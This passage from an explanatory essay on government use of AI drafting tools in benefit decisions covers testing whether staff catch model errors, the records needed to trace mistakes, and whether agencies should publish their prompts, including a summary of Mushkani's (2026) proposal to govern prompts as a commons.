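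Finally, she needs the power to overrule the model without being punished for it. If her manager counts completed cases, and disagreeing with the model always requires a written justification while agreeing takes one click, she will agree more often than she should.

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch the model's mistakes by planting errors. The share of recommendations that staff overrule is a poor measure by itself, since a rate of 1% could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading. Suppose an office slips 50 recommendations it knows to be wrong into the queue, blocks the resulting letters from going out, and finds that staff catch 20. If 4% of the model's real recommendations are wrong and staff catch those at the same rate, about 240 of the 400 errors in every 10,000 cases would get past them. The office could then slow down, or limit the tool to safer tasks.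 Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to baggage scans.

Without such tests, the reviewer may mainly serve to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The adjudicator's name is on Vigil's letter, but a manager set the target of 70 cases and someone senior bought the tool. A fair system would hold them accountable too.

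### Records that let someone trace an error

When the West Midlands chief constable gave MPs the wrong explanation, the force apparently had no quick way to find the source of the false match. A benefit office would have the same problem unless it saved the right details at the time.

| What to record | For Vigil's refusal | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact release and its settings | Which other claims went through the same version |
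| Instructions | The agency's standing instructions and the adjudicator's own request | Whether the agency's wording caused the error |
| Sources | The paragraphs of law and the pages of the file that the model received | Whether page nine ever reached the model |
| Output | The draft before anyone changed it | Whether the model wrote "You did not report a safety defect" |
| Edits | Each change, and which documents the adjudicator opened | Whether anyone checked the log |
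| People | The official who signed, and the manager who approved the tool | Who has to explain the decision |

The original output matters because running the same prompt again may not reproduce it, especially if the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model. The record of sources is probably the most useful for correcting errors across many cases. If the office learns from it that page nine never reached the model because the software cut off long attachments, it can search for every other claim with a long attachment, much as Australia could search for averaged debts.

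The AI Act requires public bodies that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months. That is enough for Vigil's first appeal if it goes quickly, but Robodebt lasted four years before the government conceded. It would be more sensible for the agency to keep the logs for as long as the case file. Recording which documents an adjudicator opened also amounts to monitoring her at work. Staff will accept this more readily if the agency uses the data to examine decisions and not to set speed targets.

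### Whether agencies should publish their prompts

A standing instruction to a model can work like a policy. If an agency tells its drafting tool to "treat staffing complaints as ordinary dissatisfaction unless the claimant mentions an injury", it has changed the test for thousands of people. Lawyers would recognise the same sentence as guidance if a manager sent it to human adjudicators. American federal agencies must make public the staff instructions that affect the public. In Britain, the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining people under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. Both principles should arguably extend to prompts.

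In *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, Mushkani (2026) proposes that an agency keep its prompts in a shared repository, like those that programmers use for software. Each prompt would have a version number, a record of who wrote it and why, and a history of changes. People could object to a prompt or suggest another. In the strictest form of the proposal, designated organisations, perhaps including a disability charity, could block a prompt until reviewers had examined it and recorded their decision, which they would have to do by a deadline. Logs would link each output to the exact prompt used to produce it.

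Mushkani tested the idea on street design in a large North American city. Community groups wrote 443 prompts, and software expanded these to 3,317. A model then judged 50 short descriptions of conflicts over street space. With one author's prompt, it chose a compromise 24% of the time. With the same model and descriptions, the figure was 48–52% for prompts from the shared collections. Twelve raters from six groups, including older people and disabled people, rated the outputs' acceptability at 5.5 out of 7 when organisations could veto prompts, compared with 4.3 for the single author's prompt.

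This is decent evidence for the proposal's main premise, that the wording of a prompt can change an outcome. It is weak evidence for the rest, because the pilot used one model, few raters and questions with no legally correct answer. Mushkani also reports that harmful outputs were fixed in less than 6 hours under stricter rules, instead of about 30, but the incidents were artificial and the times depended on assumptions about the workflow.

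One objection to publishing the instructions is that they could help people write applications that trick the model, or show fraudsters which discrepancies it ignores. Mushkani suggests publishing the history and authorship of every prompt while restricting some of the texts to authorised reviewers. For benefits, it might work to publish anything that interprets the law and restrict only the fraud checks and security filters. Claimants are entitled to know the legal test, and it isn't cheating for them to describe their circumstances in the terms the law uses.

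Well-funded organisations might also come to dominate the repository. Employers' associations can pay someone to comment on prompts, but few people who have just lost their jobs will do so. Mushkani would require contributions from a range of groups and let minority groups use the veto. But a veto makes less sense for a benefit claim than for a street, because the legislature has already decided who qualifies for unemployment pay. Neither a charity nor an employers' group should be able to negotiate that test through a prompt, though either could usefully point out that a prompt misstates it.

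Others would focus on improving the model itself, because they think a well-trained model should behave properly however the local instructions are worded. Mushkani answers that this can be tested. If the results barely change when the prompts do, governing the prompts adds little. An agency could run that test on its own closed cases before setting up any repository. It would give the model a few hundred cases with two or three versions of the instructions and count how many recommendations change.
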